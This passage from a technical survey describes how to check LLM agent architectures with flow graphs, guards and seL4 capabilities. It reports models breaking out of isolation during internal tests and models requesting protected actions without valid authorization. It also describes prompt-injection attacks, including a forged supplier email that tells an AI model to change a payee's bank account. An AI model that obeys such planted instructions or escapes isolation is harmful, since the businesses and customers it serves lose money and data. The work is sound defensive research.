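This covers most of the parts in the mapping above, and the drawings are probably easier to discuss with a client than Acme text. But the notation has no element for a permission, and the method includes no automated check. Rausch and Wittek also found that the container level loses the artifacts passed over each connection, and a data-flow check would need those artifacts. They say they aren't proposing a comprehensive architecture language. *A-SAW* (2026), which uses C4 diagrams to keep documentation up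 to date, calls the notation "deliberately informal".

Oracle's Open Agent Specification, or Agent Spec, is closer to something a program could analyse. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to define an agent once, in the text format JSON, and run it in several frameworks. In an Agent Spec workflow, one kind of edge shows which step may come next, and another shows which output feeds which input. Agent Spec distinguishes four types of tool by where they run: beside the agent, in the user's application, on a remote server, or on a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools. Software that loads a description can check, for instance, that every workflow has a starting point and every agent has an LLM.

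A search of only the data edges in an Agent Spec workflow would miss routes in many cases. Every workflow also has a conversation, which passes implicitly to all of its components, and any step or agent may add messages to it. An email summary could therefore reach the agent that makes payments without passing along a data edge. Developers can also leave out the data edges altogether, in which case components share variables by name. A translator into Acme would have to represent the conversation and these variables as shared stores. It would also have to get trust levels from elsewhere, because the components that Amini and colleagues describe don't include them.

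*Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) presents a structural check that runs before the agents do. A workflow consists of agents, stored variables, typed messages, blocks of behaviour, edges, and guards, which are conditions for running a block. Twelve rules apply to every workflow, including one that requires strong actions, such as banning a user, to pass through a single decision point.

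The checker was tested on 48 workflows for moderating social media and Wikipedia, half of them with planted flaws, and on 168 variants with the same logic but a different structure. It found every planted flaw. The paper acknowledges that this shows the program applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules cover the flaws in real systems. The analysis does not cover sandboxing, the authorization of tool calls or the content of prompts. The decision point may also be an LLM agent, which would provide no guarantee if the analysis treats every model as untrusted. Still, commercial platforms offer less. Of the ten compared in the paper, four had no design-time check.

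### Who speaks, who authorises and who acts

In the refund desk, a single arrow could mean that Reader can send a message, that it may approve a refund, or that it can make a payment happen. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, separate these into three structures:

- The communication graph has an edge from one agent to another if the first can deliver messages to the second.
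- The authorization hypergraph lists, for each protected action, the groups of people or services whose joint signatures authorise it.
- The execution graph has an edge from an agent to an action if the agent can request it. The edge is guarded if the tool checks the signatures before acting.

The authority cut κ(*x*) of an action *x* is the size of the smallest group that can authorise it. If any two of three managers can approve a refund, then κ = 2, so an attacker has to compromise two managers to obtain valid signatures for a false claim. This assumes that each manager controls a separate key and that honest managers don't sign false claims.

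In the refund desk as drawn, Reader communicates with Refund through Notes, and Refund can act through an unguarded edge to Pay, without anyone authorising anything. Someone reading the Acme description would have noticed this only if they had thought to look for a missing approver.

Zhu and colleagues gave four models 48 tasks in which the proof of authorization was invalid. Nemotron 3 Super requested the protected action in 52.1% of the trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, while GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The tool carried out none of the requests. It checked every proof with fixed code, so it was bound to refuse them. The result therefore mainly shows that a model's behaviour may reveal little about what the whole system will do. The tool still accepts a false claim if it has enough genuine signatures.

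The guarantee also depends on every protected action passing through the check. Zhu and colleagues assume this, but for a real agent, someone would have to establish it from how its components are connected.

### An agent with a shell or a browser

Each port in the refund desk stands for one function. Suppose the shop gives Refund a shell, a tool that runs any command on a computer, so that it can calculate partial refunds. This adds only one port to the description, but the agent can use it to change files, install programs and contact other computers. Dividing the tool into one port per function no longer helps, because the list of ports would include almost everything a computer can do. A browser raises the same problem, since clicking and typing can trigger any action on any site where the agent is logged in.

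The designer can deal with this by moving the boundary out to the sandbox. The agent, the shell and every program the shell can start become one untrusted component, with ports at the openings in the sandbox. Each folder the sandbox exposes is a store with read and write rights. Each network address it allows is an outside component with arrows in both directions. Each password or key inside the sandbox also gives the untrusted component whatever permissions it grants elsewhere.

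If the shell can read a file containing the key to the shop's payment provider, and the sandbox allows connections to that provider, Refund can send money through the shell without using Pay. A guard in front of Pay would not check that request. Drawing the shell as one more tool beside Orders and Pay would hide this route.

A general-purpose tool can also weaken the limits on other tools. AgentSPEX lets a developer give each agent a short list of tools, chosen from more than 50 that include web search, file operations and code execution. If the list includes code execution, leaving out the file tools may achieve little, because code can also read and write files.

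Gertler and colleagues list sandboxing and the permission model as separate parts of an agent scaffold because each can fail while the other works. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete files it was supposed to keep, and an approval rule can't contain a process that has escaped the sandbox. They propose a standard record of sandbox and permission settings, and their sample entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows that one product can have several boundaries. The operating system's isolation tools confine shell commands, but Gertler and colleagues call for separate notes on the limits for file tools and remote services. The record is meant for disclosure, and nobody could run a reachability check on it as it stands, but it lists many of the facts that a formal architecture description would need.

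The evidence on sandboxed agents in practice is mixed. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Kireev, Holz and Rieck, 2026) examined four widely used agents similar to OpenClaw and found that several of their protections failed, even against attackers with modest abilities. It concludes that established operating-system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses, but that some capabilities remain insecure by design.

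Moving the boundary also makes the results coarser. A check might prove that an agent with a shell can't contact the payment provider. But if the sandbox allows the provider's website, the check can't distinguish looking up a payment from making one, because both use the same address. To separate them, the shop would have to replace the open connection with a narrow tool or add a program that inspects each outgoing request.

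The sandbox then becomes part of the trusted base, and it is usually far larger than a guard that waits for a clerk. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by Gertler and colleagues, the company's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and other organisations' systems. Those tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. An architecture description of the test setup would probably have shown the isolation as a closed boundary, and a check would have relied on that boundary.

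## What can reachable connections prove about permissions?

No single one of the refund desk's eight permissions lets a customer's email move money, but the eight combined might. A program can check this by turning the architecture description into a graph and following the arrows.

### The flow graph and its reachable sets

The flow graph is a pair G = (V, E), where V is the set of components and E contains an arrow (u, v) whenever component u can write something that component v reads, such as a message or a file. The idea is older than LLM agents. Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) adds detailed access rules to Linux. Shankar's *Toward Automated Information Flow Integrity Verification for Security Critical Applications* used almost the same definition for programs on SELinux and found errors in the default rules for two common server programs. Guttman, Herzog and colleagues also developed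 a systematic way to work out which information-flow goals an SELinux system achieves.

For the refund desk, the last column of the permission table already lists the arrows:

```
Inbox  -> Reader        Orders -> Refund
Reader -> Reply         Refund -> Pay
Reader -> Notes         Refund -> Notes
Notes  -> Reader        Notes  -> Refund
```

The graph needs no arrow from Refund to Orders, because Orders keeps nothing from the queries it receives.

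The reachable set of a component s, written R(s), contains s and every component at the end of some chain of arrows that starts at s. Breadth-first search computes it:

1. Mark the starting component and put it in a queue.
2. Take the component at the front of the queue and look at each arrow leaving it. If the arrow leads to an unmarked component, mark that component and add it to the back of the queue.
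3. Repeat step 2 until the queue is empty. The marked components are R(s).

From Inbox, the search marks Reader, then Reply and Notes, then Refund, then Pay. Each component enters the queue at most once and the search looks at each arrow at most once, so the running time is proportional to |V| + |E|. Searching even a system with thousands of tools should take well under a second.

| Start | Can reach | Cannot reach |
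|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Reader, Reply, Notes, Refund, Pay | Orders |
| Orders | Refund, Pay, Notes, Reader, Reply | Inbox |

So a customer's words can influence a payment. A customer might write that the manager has already agreed to a full refund, Reader might copy this into Notes, and Refund might treat it as true. Order data can also travel the other way. Refund might save somebody's purchase history in Notes, and Reader might include it in an answer to a stranger.

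If the shop takes away Refund's right to write to Notes, the arrow from Refund to Notes disappears and R(Orders) shrinks to Orders, Refund and Pay. Order data can then no longer reach Reply. R(Inbox) doesn't change, because the customer's text reaches Pay through Reader's right to write notes and Refund's right to read them. Removing either right would close that route, but Refund would no longer find out which orders need a refund.

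Order data could also still leak through Pay, which is in R(Orders), because many payments carry a reference line that the recipient can read. A hijacked Refund agent could send a few pence to an attacker with a customer's address in the reference. The search will reveal this only if the designer treats Pay as a way for data, as well as money, to leave the system.

### Why no path means no influence

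The safety argument has three premises:

1. An untrusted component may do anything that its ports allow, but nothing else.
2. One component can affect another only by writing something that the other reads, directly or through components in between.
3. Every channel of this kind in the running system appears in the graph.

It follows that if no path leads from A to B, nothing A does can change what B does.

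To see why, take the desk after the change and imagine running it twice, with different data in Orders but the same emails. Inbox, Reader, Notes and Reply lie outside R(Orders), and at the start everything they can read is the same in both runs. Now consider any single step:

- If Orders, Refund or Pay takes the step, it can't alter anything that the four outside components read. If it could, the graph would have an arrow to one of them, and that component would belong to R(Orders).
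- If one of the four takes the step, it has read the same things in both runs, so it writes the same things.

Either way, what the four can read stays the same, and this remains true after any number of steps. The customers therefore get identical replies whatever Orders contains. (An LLM makes random choices, so the comparison has to give Reader the same random numbers in both runs.)

Security researchers call this property noninterference. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) describes it as the requirement that no action in one part of a system can influence what another part later sees. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) develops a version for systems where information may go from A to C only through B, as in any system with a guard.

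Chong and van der Meyden (2014), in *Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security*, connect this theory to architecture descriptions and mention AADL and Acme as languages for writing them. They give each component u a set of objects it can read, *observe*(u), and a set it can write, *alter*(u). Access controls then have to ensure four things:

- What u sees depends only on the objects in *observe*(u).
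- When u changes an object, the new value depends only on the old value and on the objects in *observe*(u).
- u can't change any object outside *alter*(u).
- If *alter*(u) and *observe*(v) have an object in common, the graph has an arrow from u to v.

In 2007, van der Meyden strengthened a theorem of Rushby's and proved that such a system satisfies a strict form of noninterference. Each component's observations depend only on actions whose effects could have reached it along the arrows.

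The proof does not depend on how capable a component is, so a clean result for today's model also covers next year's, provided the connections stay the same. Most of the risk lies in the third premise, because a missing arrow can be hard to spot. For example, if Notes marked each note as read when an agent opened it, Refund could signal to Reader by choosing which notes to open, even without write permission. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* leaves out covert channels, which are signals hidden in things not meant for communication, such as a shared server's response time. The graph also has to stay fixed. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) points out that this line of theory assumed unchanging rules about who may send information to whom, so an agent that can install tools or pass on its rights needs further analysis.

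### A path is only a possibility

Finding a path proves much less than finding none, because Reader may never copy a customer's demands into Notes, and Refund may ignore them. Miller and Shapiro describe the result of such an analysis as either a reliable "no" or a "maybe".

How often a possible problem turns out to be real depends on the method. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) tested the analyser SCAN-MCP on 100 servers that offer tools to agents. SCAN-MCP reported 20 dangerous chains of tools, and the researchers reproduced 19 of them in a sandbox. Some of its other reports failed in practice because a login or a storage service was unavailable. SCAN-MCP does more than follow connections, so a search that only did that would probably raise many more false alarms. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) found 23,866 potentially sensitive operations in 65 repositories of agent code, which it treats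 as starting points for analysis rather than as vulnerabilities.

Ordinary arrows also can't express that an action needs two things at once. If a payment requires an order number and a code from the clerk, the graph has an arrow from each source, and someone might conclude that either is enough. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) instead uses hypergraphs, in which a rule can have several inputs and applies only when all of them are present. Of 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks of tool use, 42.6% contained such a dependency. The search remains fast, taking time proportional to n + mk for n capabilities and m rules with at most k inputs each. Plain arrows are still the cautious choice for checking influence, because a customer who supplies only the order number has influenced the payment.

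### Does every route pass through the guard?

The shop can't close the route from Inbox to Pay without ending refunds, so it puts a guard in front of Pay. The shop replaces the arrow from Refund to Pay with one from Refund to Guard and another from Guard to Pay. The clerk approves payments on a separate screen, as in the invoice example.

The shop now wants mandatory passage, meaning that every path from Inbox to Pay goes through Guard. A program can check this by deleting Guard and its arrows from the graph and searching again from Inbox. This is much easier than listing all the paths, because there can be a huge number of them. The paths that remain after the deletion are exactly the ones that avoid Guard, so passage is mandatory if and only if the second search fails to reach Pay.

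In the refund desk, the second search reaches Reader, Reply, Notes and Refund but not Pay, so the design passes. The program should also confirm that Pay is reachable with Guard in place, since a desk where nobody had connected Pay would pass the deletion test too. It should then repeat the test from Reader and Refund, because an agent can go wrong on its own, and a search that starts only from Inbox would miss that. For example, no outsider took part when OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's mail.

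Suppose the shop adds a Retry service, which keeps payment requests and sends them again if the bank's server is down. A developer connects Refund to Retry and Retry to Pay. With Guard deleted, the search now reaches Pay from Refund through Retry, so the design fails the check.

Supporting services such as logging are easy to forget because people don't usually think of them as part of the main route. *Security Anti-Pattern* (2008) describes systems that pass data between networks of different secrecy through a series of filters. Every stage also has to report to a logging and monitoring process, which sends its logs to the more secret network. Data can therefore bypass the filters by going through the logging process.

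If the deletion test fails, the designer needs to know how many connections to close or guard. A minimum cut between two components is the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no path from one to the other. Its size equals the largest number of such paths that share no arrows, and standard algorithms compute it quickly.

In the original desk, the minimum cut from Inbox to Pay has size one, and removing any of the four arrows along the route closes it. The minimum cut from Orders to Reply also has size one. The two routes use different arrows, so closing both takes at least two removals. But both routes pass through Reader, Notes and Refund, so replacing Notes with a program that accepts only an order number and a reason from a fixed list would restrict both at a single point.

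The smallest cut may not be the best one. Cutting the arrow from Inbox to Reader would make the desk useless, while guarding the arrow into Pay takes only the clerk's time. The designer can instead give each arrow a weight for how much disruption cutting or guarding it would cause, then find the cut with the lowest total weight, although the weights will mostly be guesses.

### What a guard lets through

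A guard that releases every request passes the deletion test, just as it passes the type checks in AADL and Armani. Pay is still in R(Inbox), because a customer's text can affect which requests Refund makes and therefore which payments go out.

Researchers on military security met the same problem with downgraders, which are trusted components that decide which secrets may go to people with lower clearance. Chong and van der Meyden recall a 1999 objection by Roscoe and Goldsmith that, under the definition of security then in use, a single action by the downgrader "opens the floodgates" by permitting all the secret information to flow out. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (2013) accepts that policies made of arrows express only the structure of information flow and leave the details to trusted components. In one of its examples, a system must encrypt secret messages,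 except for their headers, before sending them over an insecure network. The arrows can show that every message goes through the encryption component, but not that the encryption works.

Chong and van der Meyden address this by attaching a filter function to an arrow to specify what may travel along it. In one of their examples, voters send their votes to an election authority, and the filter on the arrows back to the voters allows the authority to announce only how many people voted yes. Proving that individual votes stay secret then requires checking the access rules and checking that the authority's own code respects the filter, but it doesn't require examining the voters.

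For the refund desk, a filter on the arrow from Guard to Pay might allow a payment only if the clerk has approved it, it goes to the card that paid for the order, and it is no more than the order's price. Someone then has to check that Guard's code enforces this rule, because the graph doesn't show whether it does.

### Permission and authority

Reader's authority may go beyond its permissions, because Pay belongs to R(Reader). In Miller and Shapiro's example, Bob has no permission to read a password file, but he has the authority to read it if Alice, who has permission, sends him copies of the text.

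The reachable set is an upper limit on authority. Reader can't affect anything outside R(Reader), and it may well not be able to affect everything inside. Miller and Shapiro call a limit "arrangement-only" if it uses only the wiring, and "partially behavioral" if it also takes account of what some of the programs do. If we know only the wiring, Reader may be able to cause any payment. Once somebody has checked that Guard works, we know that Reader can cause only payments that the clerk approves. Miller and Shapiro argue that security research had neglected the behavioural kind for thirty years and had therefore "proved" some useful policies impossible. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) has since proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and several such limits.

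Authority can also shrink while the graph stays the same. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

`cp` receives two file names, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name, whereas `cat` receives two files that are already open and could do its job with access to nothing else. Similarly, a payment function that accepts any account number gives Refund the authority to pay any account. The shop could instead offer a function that accepts only an order number and returns the money to the card used for the order. The arrow from Refund to Pay and the reachable sets would stay the same, but a hijacked agent could do much less.

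### The trifecta, the Rule of Two and toxic flows

Several well-known safety rules for agents are reachability questions about particular kinds of component. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out, because prompt injection can then make the agent leak the data. In terms of the graph, the danger exists if there is a model *m* such that:

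- some source of untrusted text reaches *m*,
- some store of private data reaches *m*, and
- *m* reaches some exit.

Reader's own permissions let it read untrusted text from Inbox and send data out through Reply, but not read private data. Private data from Orders still reaches it through Notes, so a search of the graph finds the trifecta, while a check of Reader's tool list would miss it. Data can also leave indirectly. According to Willison's collection of posts on the trifecta, the security company PromptArmor showed that a poisoned web page could make Google's programming tool Antigravity collect passwords and send them out through a second agent that controlled a browser.

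A single tool provider can supply all three parts of the trifecta. Willison notes that GitHub's MCP server could read issues that anyone can post, read private code and publish changes. Each of the server's functions therefore needs its own labels.

The trifecta concerns stolen data, and a customer who tricks Refund into paying out doesn't need to steal any. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of these properties within a session:

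- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person's approval. Reader has A and C through its own tools, and Refund has B and C, so each satisfies the rule on its own. But customers' text reaches Refund through Notes, so Refund has all three. The rule therefore requires supervision of Refund, which Guard provides.

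A search from Inbox marks Notes as carrying outsiders' text, even if nobody thought to check it. Someone labeling Notes by hand might trust it because it belongs to the shop, and so miss the problem. The rule's limit to one session is a weakness for the same reason, since a new session starts with an empty conversation but keeps the notes from the last one. Meta also states that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or a user who approves warnings without reading them.

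Toxic flow analysis, which Invariant Labs (2025) introduced in a preview of the tool MCP-scan, examines sequences of tool calls. According to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), the analysis first builds a graph of the orders in which an agent might use its tools, recording how trustworthy each tool is, how sensitive its data is and whether it could be used to send data out. It then finds and scores the sequences that would break a security rule. It can also use data recorded from running agents.

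Invariant Labs says that a proper analysis must consider every combination of tools. Twenty tools have about a million combinations, but a graph search covers them all without listing them. The scores help people decide what to look at first, though a low score doesn't prove that a sequence is harmless. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) called the technique promising but early in its development.

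In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) points out that people apply all three of these checks to one agent at a time. The paper extends the Rule of Two to a whole team of agents by following the links and shared tools through which they pass text. Checking agents separately isn't enough even if each check is perfect. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system, and it analyzes the whole system as one larger agent.

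### One model with every tool

Checking reachable connections is useful for the refund desk because its two agents have different permissions. Many real agents are one model in a loop with all the tools. If the shop merged Reader and Refund into a single agent, Inbox and Orders would both lead into it, and it would lead to Reply and Pay. Removing its permission to write notes would not help, because the email and the order data would already be in the same conversation.

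A search for reachable connections is less useful in the general case. Suppose an agent has ten tools, and each one takes free text and returns a result that may depend on anything it has received. Every tool then has an arrow into the model and an arrow out of it, so every tool can reach every other. The search returns "maybe" for all 90 ordered pairs of tools, which a designer could have predicted without running it.

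Such a graph is imprecise, but it may not exaggerate what an attacker could do. Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made whatever calls an attack required. With every function available, the script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases.

Dividing the agent into separate conversations with narrow connections between them can give better answers. So can tracking more while the agent runs, for example by labeling individual values. *Bounded Agents* (2026) records which types of action a session has already used and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. The shop could use this to forbid replies to customers after a lookup in Orders. The guarantee holds only if, for every forbidden outcome, the list of forbidden combinations includes at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. The record also covers only a single session, so a saved note could carry order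 data into the next one.

The deletion test still works on a one-model agent. If Guard stands between the model and Pay, deleting Guard shows whether the model has any other path to Pay, however complicated the rest of the graph is. But in such an agent, the connections don't help Guard judge a request, because any text the agent has ever read could have shaped it. Guard therefore has to treat every request as if an attacker had written it.

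## What happened when an agent team was checked before it ran?

The refund desk is an invented example, so nobody can run it to see whether the routes in its graph are real. In a November 2026 study, Alhindi ran this kind of test on a working team of five agents, searching the team's connections before start-up and then running the team with a malicious email in its mailbox.

Alhindi ran the team on seL4, an operating-system kernel with unusually strong proofs of correctness, because a limit on an agent can fail if the code that enforces it is flawed. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's models bypassed their isolation because of a flaw in the software that enforced it.

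### Capabilities and the seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory, the processor and devices. On most computers, a program inherits the rights of the user who starts it, so an agent running under a clerk's account could open all the clerk's files. A program on the seL4 kernel inherits no rights and can act only through capabilities. A capability is a reference to one object, such as a block of memory or an endpoint for messages, together with rights to use it. The kernel keeps capabilities in memory that no program can access directly, so a hijacked agent can't forge one.

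seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code. Its proofs, checked by a program called Isabelle/HOL, show that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification says. Further proofs establish integrity, meaning that a component can change only what its capabilities allow, and confidentiality, meaning that it can learn only what they let it read. The argument that no path means no influence assumed that an untrusted component can do only what its ports allow. On a fully verified version of seL4, most of that assumption is a theorem.

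The kernel's track record supports the proofs. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no functional defects in the verified code, but some in the code that the proofs don't cover.

### From a policy file to a bootable image

Alhindi built the team with Microkit, a toolkit for seL4 systems whose structure stays fixed while they run. In Microkit, each program runs in a protection domain, which has its own memory and its own capabilities. Alhindi gave every agent and every tool a separate domain. The steps from design to running system are:

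1. The designer writes a short policy file that lists each agent's tools and the agents it may hand work to.
2. Alhindi's generator turns the policy file into a system description, an XML file that lists the domains, the channels between them and the memory they share.
3. The Microkit tool translates the system description into capDL, the capability distribution language, which lists every kernel object and every capability that each domain holds. The tool packs this list and the programs into a bootable image.
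4. When the system starts, a program called the initialiser creates exactly those objects and capabilities.

An entry in the policy file, leaving out the agent's instructions, looks like this:

```
{"name": "coordinator", "control": true,
 "tools": ["ledger", "bank_status", "add_payee"],
 "peers": ["invoice", "approval", "payment"]}
```

Each tool in the entry becomes a channel, and each peer becomes a link for handing over work. The `control` setting adds a channel to a supervisor that can stop any agent without disturbing the others.

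The full system has 22 domains, which share 43 channels and 74 memory regions. Eleven of the domains contain drivers and networking code that the generator adds. The capDL report is 60,207 lines long, which is impractical to check by eye, but its regular format makes it suitable for a program to check. The seL4 Foundation's *Capability Distribution Language (capDL)* explains that tools can use such a file to decide whether one component could ever gain access to a given resource.

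The system description is effectively an architecture description, with domains as components and channels and shared memory as connectors. A designer could also start from a standard language. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes how HAMR already generates Microkit systems from SysML v2 models. Alhindi's policy file is much shorter than such a model would be, but it has no message types or contracts.

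### The accounts-payable team

The team pays suppliers for a small firm. The email agent can only read supplier mail. The invoice agent gets invoices from the email agent and compares them with the firm's orders and receipts. The approval agent approves payments and the payment agent makes them. The coordinator takes the user's request, divides the work and maintains the bank's list of payees.

A single channel to the bank would have let any agent holding it approve and pay an invoice alone. Alhindi therefore divided the bank tool into four functions and gave each its own channel, so that every payment needs two agents.

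The kernel also attaches a number, called a badge, to every tool call. The badge identifies the calling agent, and the agent can't change it. The bank can therefore record which agent approved a payment without relying on what the agent writes about itself, and a hijacked email agent can't pose as the approval agent.

Agents hand work to each other through delegation links. A link is a pair of memory regions, one for tasks and one for replies, that exactly two agents share. Each agent can write to one region and only read the other. If an agent writes anywhere else, the kernel stops it.

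None of this limits what the agents tell each other. A sentence from a supplier can pass from the email agent to the invoice agent and then to the coordinator, and the kernel allows each step.

### Five agents that pass and a team that fails

Alhindi's check applies Meta's Rule of Two to the whole team. The policy file labels each tool function with whichever of the rule's properties it has: U for untrusted input, P for private data, and C for changing state or communicating externally. The check then has three steps:

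1. For each agent *a*, it collects F(*a*), the set of functions that *a* can call, from the capDL report.
2. It draws an arrow from agent *x* to agent *y* if *x* can write to a link region that *y* reads, or to a tool that *y* reads from.
3. It computes R(U), the set of agents reachable from those that hold a U function, and R(P) in the same way.

The team breaks the rule if

```
∃ a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(a) carries C
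```

In words, there is some agent that can act and that both untrusted text and private data can reach. The result for the accounts-payable team was:

| Agent | Functions it holds | Alone | In the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | U: inbox | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule |
| Invoice | P: records; C: ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
| Coordinator | P: bank status; C: payees, ledger, stopping agents | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
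| Approval | P: records; C: approve, ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
| Payment | P: bank status; C: pay, ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |

No agent holds all three labels, so checking each agent separately reveals no problem. But email text reaches the invoice agent and the coordinator over separate links. It then reaches the approval and payment agents through notes that the invoice agent writes in the ledger. Stopping them from reading the ledger wouldn't help, because the coordinator also sends them tasks. One supplier's email could therefore influence both of the agents needed for every payment.

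The search is simpler here than the formula suggests, because each agent can reach every other. Every delegation link carries text in both directions, and the links join all five agents. The team therefore fails for the same reason that a single agent holding all the tools would. Splitting a job among agents that exchange text freely does not satisfy the Rule of Two, however the designer divides the tools. The search would give more varied results for a team with some one-way links, or with agents that never exchange text.

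The result of Alhindi's check also depends on the labels, which a person writes by hand for whole functions. In an example from *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), two agents contribute the numbers 12 and 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. A designer might reasonably decide that neither number is private. The check would then have no P label to follow, even though the third agent ends up with a secret.

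### Replacing the email agent with a parser

The team needs only the invoice number, the order number, the total and the supplier's name from a supplier's email. Alhindi replaced the email agent with an extractor, a small conventional program that returns only these fields or reports that the email isn't an invoice. With this change, the check finds that no agent receives untrusted input, so the team complies with the rule.

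To test the prediction, Alhindi wrote an email that appears to come from a real supplier's usual address, with a genuine invoice for office chairs. The email announces a new bank account, and a note asks any AI assistant to change the account before the invoice is approved. The note claims that the firm's owner confirmed the change by phone on 29 October. A careful reader might have noticed that the email is dated 24 October, five days before the supposed call.

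The mailbox also held two honest invoices from other suppliers. Alhindi asked the coordinator to process the mailbox, and ran each version of the team 40 times from a fresh start:

| Outcome | Original team | Team with the parser |
|---|---|---|
| The note reached the coordinator | 23 runs | 0 runs |
| A supplier's account changed | 7 runs | 0 runs |
| The attacker received a payment | 0 runs | 0 runs |

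In one of the seven runs, the coordinator also replaced the accounts of the two honest suppliers. No money went to the wrong account because the approval agent had already approved each invoice with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to whatever account the list now held.

The 40 runs of the original team show that the predicted route was real, although the model followed it to the end in only some of them. The runs test only one of the routes, because only the coordinator can change an account. A different email might have tried to get a false invoice through the approval agent.

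The second team's zeros came instead from the parser, which discarded the note every time before it could reach a model. The evidence that this team is safe is therefore the parser's code rather than the number of clean runs. Forty clean runs of an unpredictable model would be weak evidence, because an attack that worked 5% of the time could easily fail in all 40.

The check doesn't examine that code. When it computes R(U), it skips the extractor, on the assumption that the extractor passes on only checked fields. Without this exception, the path from the inbox would remain, and the second team would fail as the first did. Somebody therefore has to confirm that no field can carry an instruction. The supplier's name needs the most care, because a parser that copied any text from that part of the email could copy a sentence addressed to the coordinator. A parser that accepted only names from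 the firm's list of suppliers would remove that risk.

Even if the parser makes no mistakes, the sender still chooses the numbers it reads. An attacker who knows a real order number could send a false invoice for that order, and the approval agent might approve it.

Some teams can't use a parser, for example because they have to summarise a customer's complaint. In that case, Alhindi suggests either cutting the links through which the complaint spreads or making sure that any agent it still reaches can't act or can't see private data. The designer can then run the check again to see whether the change was enough.

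### Attacks on a single agent

A second experiment measured the effect of the permissions themselves. It used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that gives an agent tasks, such as paying a bill, in a simulated world and plants an attacker's instructions in the data the agent's tools return. Alhindi ran the agent in a protection domain and left the simulated world on an ordinary computer. Each function had its own channel to a proxy domain, which issued a signed ticket for every permitted call. The simulated world carried out a call only if it came with a valid ticket.

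The model always saw the full list of functions. In one setup its domain held a channel for every function, and in the other it held channels only for those the task needed. Alhindi ran 249 attack cases three times in each setup, making 747 runs, along with 37 tasks without an attack:

| Result | Every function | Only the task's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 358 of 747 (48%) | 52 of 747 (7%) |
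| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |

Moving the agent to seL4 made little difference by itself. On an ordinary computer with every function available, attacks succeeded 52% of the time, and Alhindi attributes the small difference from the rate on seL4 to random variation in the model. With the narrower permissions, the model attempted 2,095 calls to functions that its domain had no permission to use, and the kernel refused them all.

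Under the narrower permissions, the kernel's refusals stopped 233 of the 358 attacks that had succeeded with every function available. Another 90 failed for other reasons, such as the model ignoring the planted instruction that time. The remaining 35 succeeded again, and 17 attacks that had failed before now succeeded, which brings the total to 52.

All 52 used only functions that the user's own task required. About half used `send_money`, which the agent had so that it could pay a bill, to pay the attacker instead. A capability for `send_money` lets the agent call the function but doesn't restrict who gets the money. A defence that checks the recipient could refuse such a payment.

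Alhindi's attack script, which stands in for an agent that the attacker fully controls, worked in 248 of 249 cases when every function was available. When only the task's functions were available, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 attacks (73%). It blocked 80% in the workplace-chat tasks but 68% in the banking tasks, where the agent more often needs the same function that the attacker wants.

For a designer who treats the model as untrusted, the 67 matter more than the 7% success rate. The 7% depends partly on how often gpt-4o-mini, the small and now dated OpenAI model used throughout the study, obeyed the planted text and carried out the attack correctly. A different model could succeed more or less often. The script doesn't depend on any model, so its result shows how many of these particular attacks the permissions leave open.

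Neither figure measures the benefit of seL4 over other ways of enforcing the same permissions. A list of allowed tools in the scaffold would have blocked the same calls by the fooled model. For the script, the check would have had to run outside the agent's process, but it could still have run on an ordinary kernel. seL4 should be much harder to bypass than an ordinary kernel, but none of the AgentDojo attacks targeted the kernel.

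The permissions were also close to ideal. Alhindi took them from AgentDojo's reference solutions, which list the functions each task requires. A firm that sets up an agent before knowing the day's tasks would have to grant more permissions, and its results would probably fall between the two columns.

The effect on task completion is also uncertain. The drop from 68% to 58% was not statistically significant (p = 0.267), but a real drop of that size could easily go undetected with only 37 tasks. Some tasks failed because the model tried a function it could see but couldn't call, so hiding those functions might help. The study used only two of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

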